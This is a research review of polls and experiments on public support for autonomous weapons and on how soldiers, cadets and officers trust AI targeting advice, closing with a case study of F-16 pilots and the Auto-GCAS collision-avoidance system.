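Gallup and its partner surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026, a few months after the war with Iran began. The summary in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) covers use of AI, trust in it and training. It gives no new figure on weapons, so it does not show whether opinion on them has changed since 2025 because of the war.

Two other American polls from early 2026 did ask about autonomous weapons. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) polled 1,976 adults on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank. It found that 21 per cent wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49 per cent wanted research without deployment, and 13 per cent opposed even research. Seventy-one per cent agreed that the United States should research and develop such weapons, even if it never deployed them,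 to understand them and to defend against enemies who might use them.

That statement reminds people of a rival, as Gallup's second question did, yet it seems to have persuaded almost nobody. About 70 per cent had already accepted at least research when they chose among the three options. Many Americans apparently want their country to understand such weapons and be able to build them if it had to. Gallup asked about "developing" weapons, which can mean either laboratory work or fielding a system, so its 53 per cent may include many people who would oppose deployment.

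Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned its *National Tracking Poll* (2026) of 2,200 adults on 6–8 March 2026, during the Iran war. 57 per cent rejected the idea that AI weapons should ever decide on their own to take a human life, and 29 per cent accepted it. Three quarters agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment" and not be left "entirely" to AI. Morning Consult got a similar figure, 79 per cent, when it asked whether a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The 57 per cent is more informative than ARI's three quarters, because the statement about "meaningful human judgment" is hard to disagree with.

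These numbers do not form a trend, because each pollster described a different weapon and a different decision. They also don't distinguish views of AI from views of the war. The Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) found that the public was divided over the war by November 2026.

### What happens when researchers change one thing

Survey experiments give better evidence of causes than ordinary polls do. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, published an early experiment in 2016. Respondents who read no added context opposed developing autonomous weapons by 48 to 38 per cent, with 15 per cent unsure. Gallup's first question produced almost the same split nine years later. The match may be partly luck, because Horowitz used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), but it gives no sign that Americans had grown used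 to the idea in between.

Other groups in his experiment read that the weapons would protect American troops or were more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Jungherr and colleagues cite his article among research that links a stronger sense of threat to support for force, defence spending and military innovation.

The most direct test of a rival's influence comes from a preprint. *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) surveyed 2,500 Americans and told a randomly chosen group of them that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. This raised support for such weapons. The result confirms the direction of the change in Gallup's poll, and the random selection avoids that poll's main weakness.

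Information about allies raised support, as did information about rivals. The three researchers interpret their findings as evidence that security concerns can override opposition to taboo weapons. That explanation fits the result for rivals better than the result for allies, since an American has little reason to fear a British autonomous drone. News that an ally is building one may instead make the weapon seem normal, workable or respectable, and news about a rival could have some of the same effect. If so, some of the apparent fear of falling behind is closer to conformity, and a ban that allies joined might reduce support even while a rival kept building.

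The same study found that competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. This is consistent with voters wanting the weapon if a rival has it but also supporting a treaty, so governments that develop such weapons while negotiating limits on them are not necessarily acting against public opinion.

Accuracy seems to influence people even more than other countries' programmes do. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports a June 2022 survey in which 999 Americans imagined a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. A commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village, using either a drone whose remote pilot decides what to hit or one whose software decides. When the scenario gave no error rates, only 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone.

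Other groups also read how often each type of drone had mistaken civilians for insurgents in earlier operations. When the two types had made this mistake equally often, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone doubled. When the piloted drone was modestly more likely to make it, the odds rose about another tenfold. Applied to the initial 7 per cent, these ratios imply that support rose to about 13 per cent and then to about 61 per cent. A much larger accuracy advantage produced no statistically significant further increase.

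The starting point of 7 per cent partly reflects an assumption that autonomous drones are more likely to hit the wrong people. A separate sample of 300 Americans, given the scenario without error rates, put that risk at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. But this assumption does not explain all of the aversion, since people who thought the two drones equally risky still tended to prefer the piloted one.

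That experiment had only American respondents and an insurgent target, and people may approve of almost any weapon against terrorists. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Anja Dahlmann therefore ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, summarised in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* They preregistered their hypotheses and methods. Different respondents received different information about how risky the targeting was, and the imagined enemy was either an aggressive state or a terrorist group. Information about risk changed support in similar ways in all four countries, while the type of enemy had no significant effect.

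This may seem to conflict with the finding that rivals matter, but the researchers changed different things and asked about different decisions.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and colleagues | Whether rivals or allies are developing the weapons | Support for the weapons and for global limits | More support for the weapons, no change on limits |
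| *Algorithmic Aversion?* | How often each drone misidentifies civilians | Which drone a commander should use | Large shift to the more accurate drone |
| Rosendorf and colleagues | Targeting risk, and whether the enemy is a terrorist group or a state | Using autonomous weapons | Risk matters, type of enemy does not |

Learning that a rival is building a weapon changes how risky it seems to go without it. Naming the target only tells respondents whom the weapon would be used against, and even describing the enemy as an aggressive state doesn't tell them whether it has autonomous weapons too. Someone might want her country to own such weapons as a deterrent but decide whether to fire them based on their accuracy, not on who the enemy is. The target's identity could also have shown no effect because two effects offset each other, if respondents have less sympathy for terrorists but see a hostile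 army as more dangerous.

When military AI is used openly in a war, the public sees who has it and hears reports about how often it hits the wrong people. None of these experiments told people about both a rival's progress and a record of civilian deaths, so it is unclear which would affect opinion more. The large shift in the drone experiment suggests that a government could lose much of the support it gains from a rival's progress if its own systems appeared to hit the wrong people often.

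### Do leading scenarios measure public conscience?

Horowitz's 2016 experiment started an argument about what such research can prove. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons cite public opposition partly because the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule exists. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts-Amherst, had tested the campaigners' claim in a 2013 survey and found that about 55 per cent of Americans opposed the weapons. Horowitz concluded from his own results that it was too early to say that public opposition put autonomous weapons in violation of the clause.

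Carpenter objected on the academic blog Duck of Minerva. She argued that researchers who want to know what people believe should ask a neutral question and let them explain their answers, because a leading scenario can produce almost any answer. She also thought Horowitz's scenarios were one-sided. They encouraged people to assume that the weapons saved soldiers or worked well, but none described robots that malfunctioned or killed civilians.

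Her deeper objection was that the experiment measured when people abandon a moral view for practical reasons, which doesn't show that they lack one. She compared it to polling on torture. More people approve of torture if a pollster describes a ticking bomb and assumes that torture works, yet most Americans opposed it throughout George W. Bush's presidency, even when pollsters offered such scenarios. When she asked people to explain their views on autonomous weapons, most supporters said they wanted to protect their own forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles.

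Carpenter noted that 50 per cent of Horowitz's respondents still opposed autonomous weapons after reading the favourable scenarios. Since 48 per cent opposed them without any scenario, either the gains in support came from people who had been unsure or the two figures measure different things.

Horowitz, in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He wanted to know whether the way politicians and campaigners present the weapons could change opinion, and found that it could. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so even a neutral question may record opinions that they form on the spot. Such a question is also biased, because pacifists who oppose all weapons will say that they oppose autonomous ones, even though autonomy is not their reason.

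He denied that his design favoured the weapons, since some respondents read that the weapons were no more effective than the alternatives. He had left out a scenario in which the weapons performed worse, because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them to begin with and he expected such a scenario to increase that opposition. If even favourable scenarios had not changed people's views, that would have been strong evidence of a deep objection. He also questioned whether conscience excludes thinking about consequences, since the Martens Clause contains nothing to that effect.

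Carpenter has the stronger legal argument. A view that weakens under pressure can still be a moral view, and people often act against their conscience when they are afraid. But Horowitz's question is more useful for predicting how the public will react when a rival gains an advantage, because people will hear about the rival from officials and companies with a stake in that reaction. Carpenter's complaint about one-sided scenarios applies here too. Opponents in a real debate would bring up civilian deaths, so an experiment that leaves them out will make it look easier to win public support for the weapons than it is.

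### Opposition that would survive a rival's progress

Horowitz and Maxey's later study, *Morally opposed?* (2026), partly bridges the disagreement by separating two questions that Carpenter had treated as one. The first is whether people hold a view as a moral conviction, and the second is whether the view concerns the weapon itself or its results. Together, the answers give four types of reasoning. For example, one opponent may believe with moral conviction that no machine should ever kill a person, and another may believe with equal conviction that civilians must not die because of software errors. Proof that the machine makes fewer errors than a soldier should sway the second but not the first. Others may oppose the weapons without moral conviction, perhaps because they dislike the idea of unmanned combat or doubt that the technology works.

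Two national surveys of Americans supported this division. Moral conviction was common, but opponents had different reasons, and some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Moral language in a poll is therefore a poor guide to whether opposition will last. An international Ipsos poll cited in *Algorithmic Aversion?* found a similar mixture. Of those who opposed the weapons, 66 per cent thought that letting machines decide to kill would "cross a moral line", 53 per cent thought nobody would be accountable, and 42 per cent worried about malfunctions. These figures total 161 per cent, so many opponents had more than one objection.

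These surveys give only a rough estimate of how many opponents would stay opposed. In Gallup's poll, 32 per cent still opposed developing the weapons if other nations had done so first. In the drone experiment, the odds ratios imply that a little over a third still wanted a human pilot when the autonomous drone was much more accurate. These may not be the same people, and a stronger argument might persuade some of them. But the figures suggest that this minority could sustain a campaign but couldn't win a vote on its own.

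An experiment on other weapons shows how much stronger an aversion can be. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 Americans in January 2023 to compare ten pairs of strikes on a Chinese or Russian factory that supplied warships in a conflict with Japan. For each strike, the researchers randomly combined one of six weapon types with a 65 or 95 per cent chance of success and "some", "many" or "a massive amount" of deaths. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects responses when the others stay the same.

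Expected casualties had the most influence on people's choices, but the type of weapon also mattered. People liked cyberattacks best, followed by conventional, cluster, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The differences among the last three were small, with nuclear strikes only 0.14 standard deviations less popular than chemical ones and 0.12 less popular than biological ones. Even when a nuclear strike was more likely to succeed than the alternative, people chose the alternative 76 per cent of the time. They often rejected strikes with weapons they liked less even when those strikes would have killed fewer people.

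The six weapon types in this ranking did not include autonomous weapons. The drone experiment suggests that people are averse to them, but less strongly. Most people rejected the autonomous drone when error rates were equal, which looks like a taboo, but a majority chose it when it was modestly more accurate. The popularity of cyberattacks also shows that Americans do not object to a weapon merely because it is new and runs on software. They probably object more to autonomous weapons because they associate them with killing people, whereas they associate cyberattacks with damage to computers.

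### Nine countries before the Iran war

Most of this research is American, and a rival's public may react differently. Jungherr and colleagues asked 1,000 people each in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7. Fully autonomous killing was the least accepted use everywhere. Support fell as uses became more lethal and more automated, most sharply when a lethal system no longer needed a person.

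Even so, the British average of 3.89 for fully autonomous killing was the only one below 4, the middle of the scale. These results look more permissive than those of the American poll from March 2026, in which 57 per cent opposed letting AI weapons decide to kill. The wording probably explains much of the gap. Jungherr and colleagues described a "defense system" that automatically "detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield", while the American pollsters asked about taking "a human life". The researchers expect that describing an offensive weapon would have drawn more principled opposition. An average slightly above the middle may also reflect many people having no firm opinion.

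Chinese and Taiwanese respondents were more supportive than Europeans and distinguished less between lethal and non-lethal uses. Rosendorf and colleagues also found the highest support in China. If these answers are candid, which is hard to know in a country that punishes political dissent, the Chinese government faces less public resistance than its Western rivals. Still, support varied far more within countries than between them, with differences between countries accounting for only about 5 per cent of the variation.

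People's views of AI in general were the best predictor of their support for its military uses. Each additional point in their rating of AI's benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each point of approval of military force. Principled opposition to machines that kill had almost no relationship with support for the six uses taken together, though it was associated with lower support for fully autonomous killing. People who oppose such machines on principle may therefore have no objection to AI that analyzes satellite images or suggests targets.

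People who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of its military use, with each additional point on the risk scale associated with 0.10 points more support. The researchers had expected the opposite. Their first explanation is the security dilemma, in which people who think AI is powerful and dangerous want their own country to have it because other countries will. Their second is that people who rate the risks highly regard AI as important, and people who know more about it may see both its promise and its dangers.

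The survey gives little support to the first explanation, though its resemblance to the results from Gallup and from DiGiuseppe and colleagues makes it attractive. The four risk questions concerned lost jobs, loss of control over people's lives, manipulated voters and threats to humanity, and none mentioned a foreign military. People who fear other countries should also have less faith in international rules, yet those with more confidence in the international order were more supportive of military AI, also by 0.10 points. People who distrusted Russia more were more supportive in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, but each point of distrust was associated with an increase of only 0.04 or 0.05.

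The way some people answer questionnaires may also explain both of the results that the researchers did not expect. People who tend to agree with every statement or choose high numbers on every scale would report high benefits, high risks, confidence in the international order and support for military AI. Whatever the reason, the relationship between perceived risk and support is weak. Support is only 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale at the highest level of perceived risk than at the lowest. The safest conclusion is that worrying about AI does not necessarily lead people to oppose its military use.

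### Blame after civilian deaths

Most of these surveys ask about weapons before anything has gone wrong. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments on a representative sample of Americans. They varied how much a drone decided for itself and asked whom people blamed when a mistake killed civilians. Respondents blamed the operator less when the drone was more autonomous. Interpersonal trust also fell as autonomy rose, but trust in the drone's reliability hardly changed.

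The finding on reliability is hard to reconcile with the view of the 300 Americans who thought an autonomous drone much more likely to hit civilians than a piloted one. The results possibly differ because those people rated both drones side by side, which draws attention to the difference. Someone who reads about only one drone may never think about how a pilot would have done.

People who blame the operator less may not be less angry. They could direct their anger at the commander who sent the drone, the company that built it or the government that bought it, and a campaign against any of these would affect policy more than punishing one soldier. Their anger could also disappear because nobody seems responsible. *Algorithmic Aversion?* found that 57 per cent of a separate sample thought legal accountability would be harder to establish for an autonomous drone, but people who thought so were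 no less likely to choose it. Promising that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths did not raise support either. Accountability seems to have little influence on these hypothetical choices, despite its prominence in the legal debate.

### From opinion to decisions

Public attitudes matter for a race only if they affect what governments and companies do. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which polling data changed politicians' views on international issues and public resistance made military officers more reluctant to recommend force. These experiments also recorded answers to researchers' questions, though from people closer to the decisions.

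The American debate over cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets, shows that politics can change who objects to a weapon. Respondents in the strike experiment liked these weapons less than ordinary bombs, and most countries have banned them. The Biden administration sent them to Ukraine anyway. A plurality of Democrats came to support the decision, while a majority of Republicans opposed it, although Republicans are usually more willing to support military force. People's views of the president and the war in Ukraine may have mattered more than their views of the weapon.

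Military AI could divide Americans in a similar way. In Morning Consult's poll, 35 per cent of Republicans and 16 per cent of Democrats favoured deploying AI-controlled weapons. The pollsters also asked about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Overall, 53 per cent of respondents thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict such uses, and 29 per cent thought they should not. Support was 58 per cent among Democrats and 43 per cent among Republicans. But 56 per cent of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute, so many were judging something they had only just learned about.

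## Experiments on whether soldiers trust AI advice

Unlike voters, soldiers have to decide whether to act on military AI's advice. Their government gains little from buying the technology if they ignore it, but if they follow it too readily, they repeat its mistakes. In 2003, Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people in two accidents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an established habit of relying on the automatic settings.

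### A test on 9,000 civilians

Horowitz and Kahn tested whether people who understand AI better also rely on it more sensibly. They recruited 9,000 adults in Britain, France, Sweden, the United States, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Each participant looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten real ones, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had only 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

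In most rounds, a teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then offered a recommendation, and the person could keep or change the first answer. The teammate had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through both, and its recommendation was randomly right or wrong. These variations made eight conditions. In a ninth, the person received no recommendation and the first answer stood.

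People who give up a right answer for a wrong recommendation show automation bias, and people who keep a wrong answer against a right recommendation may be showing algorithm aversion. But the main results cover how often people switched their answers, whether for better or worse. The study measured people's background in AI with a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent among those with a moderate background, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most.

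Horowitz and Kahn liken this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their interpretation, people who know least about AI are most averse to it, those who know slightly more rely on it too much, and reliance levels off near the right amount among the best informed.

The curve is easier to accept than this interpretation of it. The best-informed people switched less often than the least informed, so by that measure alone they were the most averse. Whether they were well calibrated depends on whether their changes were good ones. Among people who had done badly while practising, the share of AI-prompted changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. That supports the interpretation, but very few people were at the top of the scale, and only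 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

Many respondents also had good reason to take advice from any source, because they did little better than chance on their own. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5. Those who got every practice round wrong later switched after more than 25 per cent of AI recommendations, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. Trained aircraft spotters would have more reason to trust their own judgment, so the public's switching rate may overstate how readily they would defer to AI.

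People with above-average trust in AI switched considerably more often when the algorithm had been extensively tested, but those with below-average trust paid little attention to testing. Showing test results to an army's most doubtful operators may therefore do little to win them over.

### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at West Point. They emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the experiment. They compared these cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

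The cadets started out more excited about AI than the civilians. The share who found it exciting exceeded the share who disagreed by 79.5 percentage points among cadets and 61.6 points among civilians. But the cadets also worried more about its dangers, by 36.2 points to 16.2 on the same measure, and unlike the civilians, they did not on balance think AI more accurate than people. On a combined trust score from 0 to 1, the two groups were almost level, at 0.61 and 0.59.

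| Measure | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of easier rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (estimated share of easier rounds where it was wrong) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice (share of easier rounds with AI advice) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched after advice from a well-tested source, AI or human | 8.5% | 11.7% |
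| Switched after advice from a source still in testing, AI or human | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the civilians did. The first two rates for this error are low because they cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The second two cover only rounds with wrong advice and adjust for differences between the groups in age, sex, practice score, background in AI and trust in it. The cadets made only 20 such errors, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But their lower rate is more impressive because they probably gave more right answers to begin with, and so had more chances to be misled.

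Kahn and colleagues conclude from the nearly equal rates of rejection that training had not made the cadets any less averse to good advice. The counts do not support this well. The paper treats advice as followed only if the person switched to it, so a cadet whose correct first answer the AI confirmed seems to count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues describe limiting the test to advice that contradicted the first answer, but the paper counts 516 rounds, nearly as many as would be expected without that limit. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, that number would be about 524.

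The advice would have been right in about half of those 516 rounds, or about 258, and the paper reports that cadets rejected correct advice 229 times. If all 229 rejections were real, cadets who got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right must have started with a wrong answer in almost nine out of ten of the rounds where the AI was right, which is hard to believe. The experiment is therefore good evidence that cadets resist bad advice better than young civilians do, but it is weak evidence of how often either group rejects good advice.

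The cadets switched more often when the source was well tested (a rate of 0.085) than when it was still in testing (0.046). Whether the source was an AI or a person made no significant difference (0.065 against 0.061). These rates come from the paper's comparison of conditions, where the overall rate was 0.065 for cadets and 0.116 for civilians. The paper's summary statistics give 0.14 and 0.23 for what appears to be the same behaviour, so figures from the two sets should not be mixed.

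The cadets based their trust on a description of the source's testing. An army would want its officers to consider testing, but doing so could not have improved the cadets' answers in this experiment, because the "well-tested" source was wrong as often as the other one. In a real unit, that description comes from a company or a headquarters with an interest in getting the system used. If officers rely on it, how well their trust is calibrated will depend on how honest the description is.

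It is also unclear why the cadets differed from the civilians. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after chatbots had become common. Willingness to take a machine's advice may well have changed in those years, even though, as Kahn and colleagues point out, recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. The civilians also came from nine countries, and the statistical adjustment does not include nationality. West Point may also attract or select people who already think for themselves under pressure.

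Even the most natural explanation, that cadets did better because they knew more about AI, has weak support. Cadets scored far higher on AI knowledge, but background in AI had no significant relationship with following wrong advice once the analysis controlled for being a cadet. General military training or motivation could matter more. The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) therefore goes beyond the evidence. In the same article, Horowitz more carefully called the cadets' training "probably not representative of the average military right now".

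### What senior officers want from a system

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, who are much closer than cadets to running a targeting cell. Paul Lushenko, an army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, conducted it in October 2023. He asked the officers to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary. Each officer rated nine versions of the technology, which varied at random in nine features. Nearly a hundred officers gave usable answers, according to his account for West Point's Modern War Institute.

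Trust runs from 0 to 1 in the results, with 0.5 as the neutral point.

| Feature | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest level instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Autonomy | Full instead of shared with a person | −0.09 |
| Regulation | International instead of none | +0.09 |
| Purpose | Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
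| Contribution to the mission | High instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Platform | Ground, air or space | No clear effect |
| Other users | Rivals, allies or partners | No clear effect |

Saving more American soldiers, the ninth feature, also raised trust, though by less than civilian deaths lowered it. One officer wrote that he would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many US soldiers. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But average trust for most versions was around 0.65, which is above neutral, and it fell below 0.5 when civilian deaths were highest. The officers also trusted manually operated systems less than ones in which a person and the machine shared control, which looks more like a demand for supervision than a rejection of machines.

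News that China or Russia had the same technology did not change soldiers' trust in it, whereas news of other countries' programmes raises civilians' support for autonomous weapons. These results are compatible because a rival's purchase of a system may be a reason to want it but is poor evidence that it works. One officer thought it could even be a bad sign, since China might have developed countermeasures along with the technology.

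The experiment supports narrower conclusions than its title suggests. Lushenko presents the findings as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but the officers read about a technology used by ground forces. They also learned in advance what results it produced, whereas an operator has to decide before anyone knows how many civilians will die.

A separate experiment at the same two colleges that month produced Lushenko's best-known finding, that officers can approve of systems they do not trust. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023), four groups of officers read about AI that informed either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. A fifth group read a scenario without those details. Trust was 18.8 per cent lower than in the fifth group when a machine oversaw strategic decisions, and 10.5 per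 cent lower when people did. Support exceeded trust most clearly for battlefield decisions under machine oversight.

Lushenko thinks officers feel pressure from above. In a War College podcast, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke's *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, he said senior officers had been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust" because military leaders describe them as vital for staying ahead. The survey did not measure such pressure, and officers might have other reasons. They might support buying an unreliable system so that the army can test and improve it, or because they expect a slower force to lose. Whichever explanation is right, officers' scepticism need not hold back adoption, because they can recommend a system they doubt.

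Younger people in uniform appear to demand less of AI. In November 2023 Lushenko extended the first survey to cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities, and nearly 500 completed it. They trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with inaccurate ones, especially if the technologies contributed most to the mission. This is compatible with the West Point results, because Kahn and colleagues compared cadets with civilians, while Lushenko compared them with officers decades older.

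### When a strike would kill civilians

Mistaking a picture of a friendly aircraft for an enemy one in a survey has no consequences, and the West Point task did not mention bystanders. *Black Box Warfare*, by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, came closer to a real targeting decision. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026; abstract reprinted in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*).

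*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. This preference was particularly strong when heavy civilian harm was likely. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study, but criticizes legal scholars for often assuming that soldiers will automatically approve a machine's targets, without testing the idea.

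Together with Lushenko's results, the Israeli results suggest that aversion to AI advice depends on what is at stake. The West Point cadets treated human and AI advice about aircraft almost identically, while the Israelis became wary of AI when approving its advice meant killing civilians. The populations and tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the older research that Horowitz and Kahn cite, in which people become more cautious about algorithms as decisions become more serious.

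This caution may be justified. A lower approval rate does not by itself show that the rejected strikes were sound, and an officer may be right to demand stronger evidence from software before accepting dozens of civilian deaths. Similarly, a higher approval rate after an explanation does not by itself show better judgment. Explanations are useful if they help people tell good targets from bad ones, and the abstract reports "more thoughtful evaluations". But if an explanation merely made every recommendation more persuasive, approval of AI-generated strikes would rise to the same level as for human intelligence, and more strikes would be wrong.

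People may also disregard a system without distrusting it. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project in which researchers put participants through realistic simulations of lethal-force decisions and recorded their choices instead of asking for their opinions. The researchers concluded that people sometimes do not consider an AI tool's data at all. An army could therefore buy a decision-support system and train people to use it without changing many decisions.

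Operators' doubts can also matter less than their orders. Early reports on Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected militants, described operators who had only seconds to check each target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. They add that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation, not from operator bias.

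Soldiers can be more sceptical of each AI recommendation and still carry out far more strikes, because the system can propose many more targets. Shereshevsky illustrates this by comparing a human team that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds fifty a day. The system would propose more than 18,000 targets a year, and officers who rejected nine out of ten would still approve about 1,800.

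### Differences between people and changes over time

Horowitz and Kahn's curve compares different people at one time, so it doesn't show that one person goes from wary beginner to overconfident novice to sensible expert. Kahn and colleagues come close to reading it that way when they describe the cadets as starting "further along the curve". But people with a middling background in AI may have become interested in it because they already liked it, and those with the most may be engineers who doubted software long before they studied machine learning.

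The ten rounds can't show how trust develops either. Respondents received feedback on their own answers during practice, but they couldn't get to know a particular adviser because its identity, testing and accuracy changed at random from round to round. A soldier who works with one system every day sees it succeed and fail, and hears what colleagues think of it. The five harder rounds also always followed the five easier ones, so if people relied on advice more towards the end, either difficulty or habit could explain it.

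Such experience could raise or lower trust. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. On that evidence, a reliable system might gradually make its users careless. Lushenko cites the opposite pattern, in which high initial trust declines as users encounter errors, and acknowledges that his own survey cannot show how attitudes change. The gap between his cadets and senior officers does not settle the matter, because today's cadets may grow more sceptical with age and experience or may belong to a generation that stays more trusting.

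In the podcast with Lushenko, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that people who are used to a technology do not necessarily understand it, and may have stopped noticing problems they were once right to worry about. Reported scepticism could fall because soldiers had learned when a system works or because they had stopped checking it, and a survey would not show which. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same soldiers, record when the system was right, and compare them with similar units that did not have it.

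## How operators' trust changes with use

The US Air Force has sponsored something close to such a study, on F-16 pilots and a system that takes over the controls when the plane is about to hit the ground. Researchers interviewed and surveyed the system's test pilots between 2012 and 2014. After the Air Force began installing the system in its fleet in September 2014, the researchers started a second, planned four-year study of pilots who flew with it in ordinary squadrons.

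### A system that takes the controls

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, is designed to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Pilots do this when they become disoriented, fixate on a target or black out in a tight turn. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, says on its page *Auto GCAS* that such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The software predicts collisions from the aircraft's position, its flying characteristics and a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts one, it waits until the last moment, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then hands back control. The pilot does not have to do anything, but can override the system or switch it off.

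Pilots met the idea with "fierce resistance", according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), slides that the Air Force had cleared for release in 2017. One practical worry was that a system that pulled up too early could spoil a low-level attack. Other objections had more to do with pride. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that some people in the Air Force believed these crashes weeded out weak pilots, so good pilots did not need the system. Test pilots tended to say that it would help their colleagues, without mentioning themselves. There were also rumours that the system did not work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed had it installed.

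The engineers could do little about pride, but they could address early pull-ups. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they were no longer comfortable and rated their anxiety. The engineers concluded from these flights that the system should step in only when about 1.5 seconds remained to avoid the ground, by which time a pilot would already have acted. Their design rules, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to get in the pilot's way, and to avoid collisions. Preventing crashes was the system's whole purpose, but ranking it third makes sense because a pilot who found the system annoying would have switched it off.

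Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) report in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that this absence of false alarms did more than anything else to win the test pilots' trust. The pilots also trusted the system more because they had seen it work, because it used the manoeuvre they had learned in training, and because two arrows on the display moved closer together as the pull-up approached. In interviews, pilots said they were more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot presented it, rather than a manager or an engineer.

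Koltai and colleagues asked the test pilots to mark on a graph how much they had trusted the system at first and how much they trusted it now, compared with what they thought it could do. Most of the 11 who did so trusted it too little at first and ended up close to the ideal line, where trust matches perceived capability, though still slightly below it. Sixty-four per cent of the pilots said they would accept automation that does the whole job and only afterwards tells the human what it did. The pilots with the least experience of Auto-GCAS were the least willing to accept this.

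This graph is weaker evidence of calibrated trust than it looks. The pilots had worked with the system for a median of two and a half years, so they reported their starting points from memory. They also judged its capability themselves, so the graph shows only that they believed their trust was about right. All of them had helped to test the system, which may have led them to judge it more favorably, as the researchers acknowledge.

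### The squadrons

Squadron pilots had no such stake in the system. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes plans to visit bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea and to survey pilots more widely. The timing was fortunate for the researchers, because in February 2015 the system was credited with its first rescue, of an F-16 over Syria.

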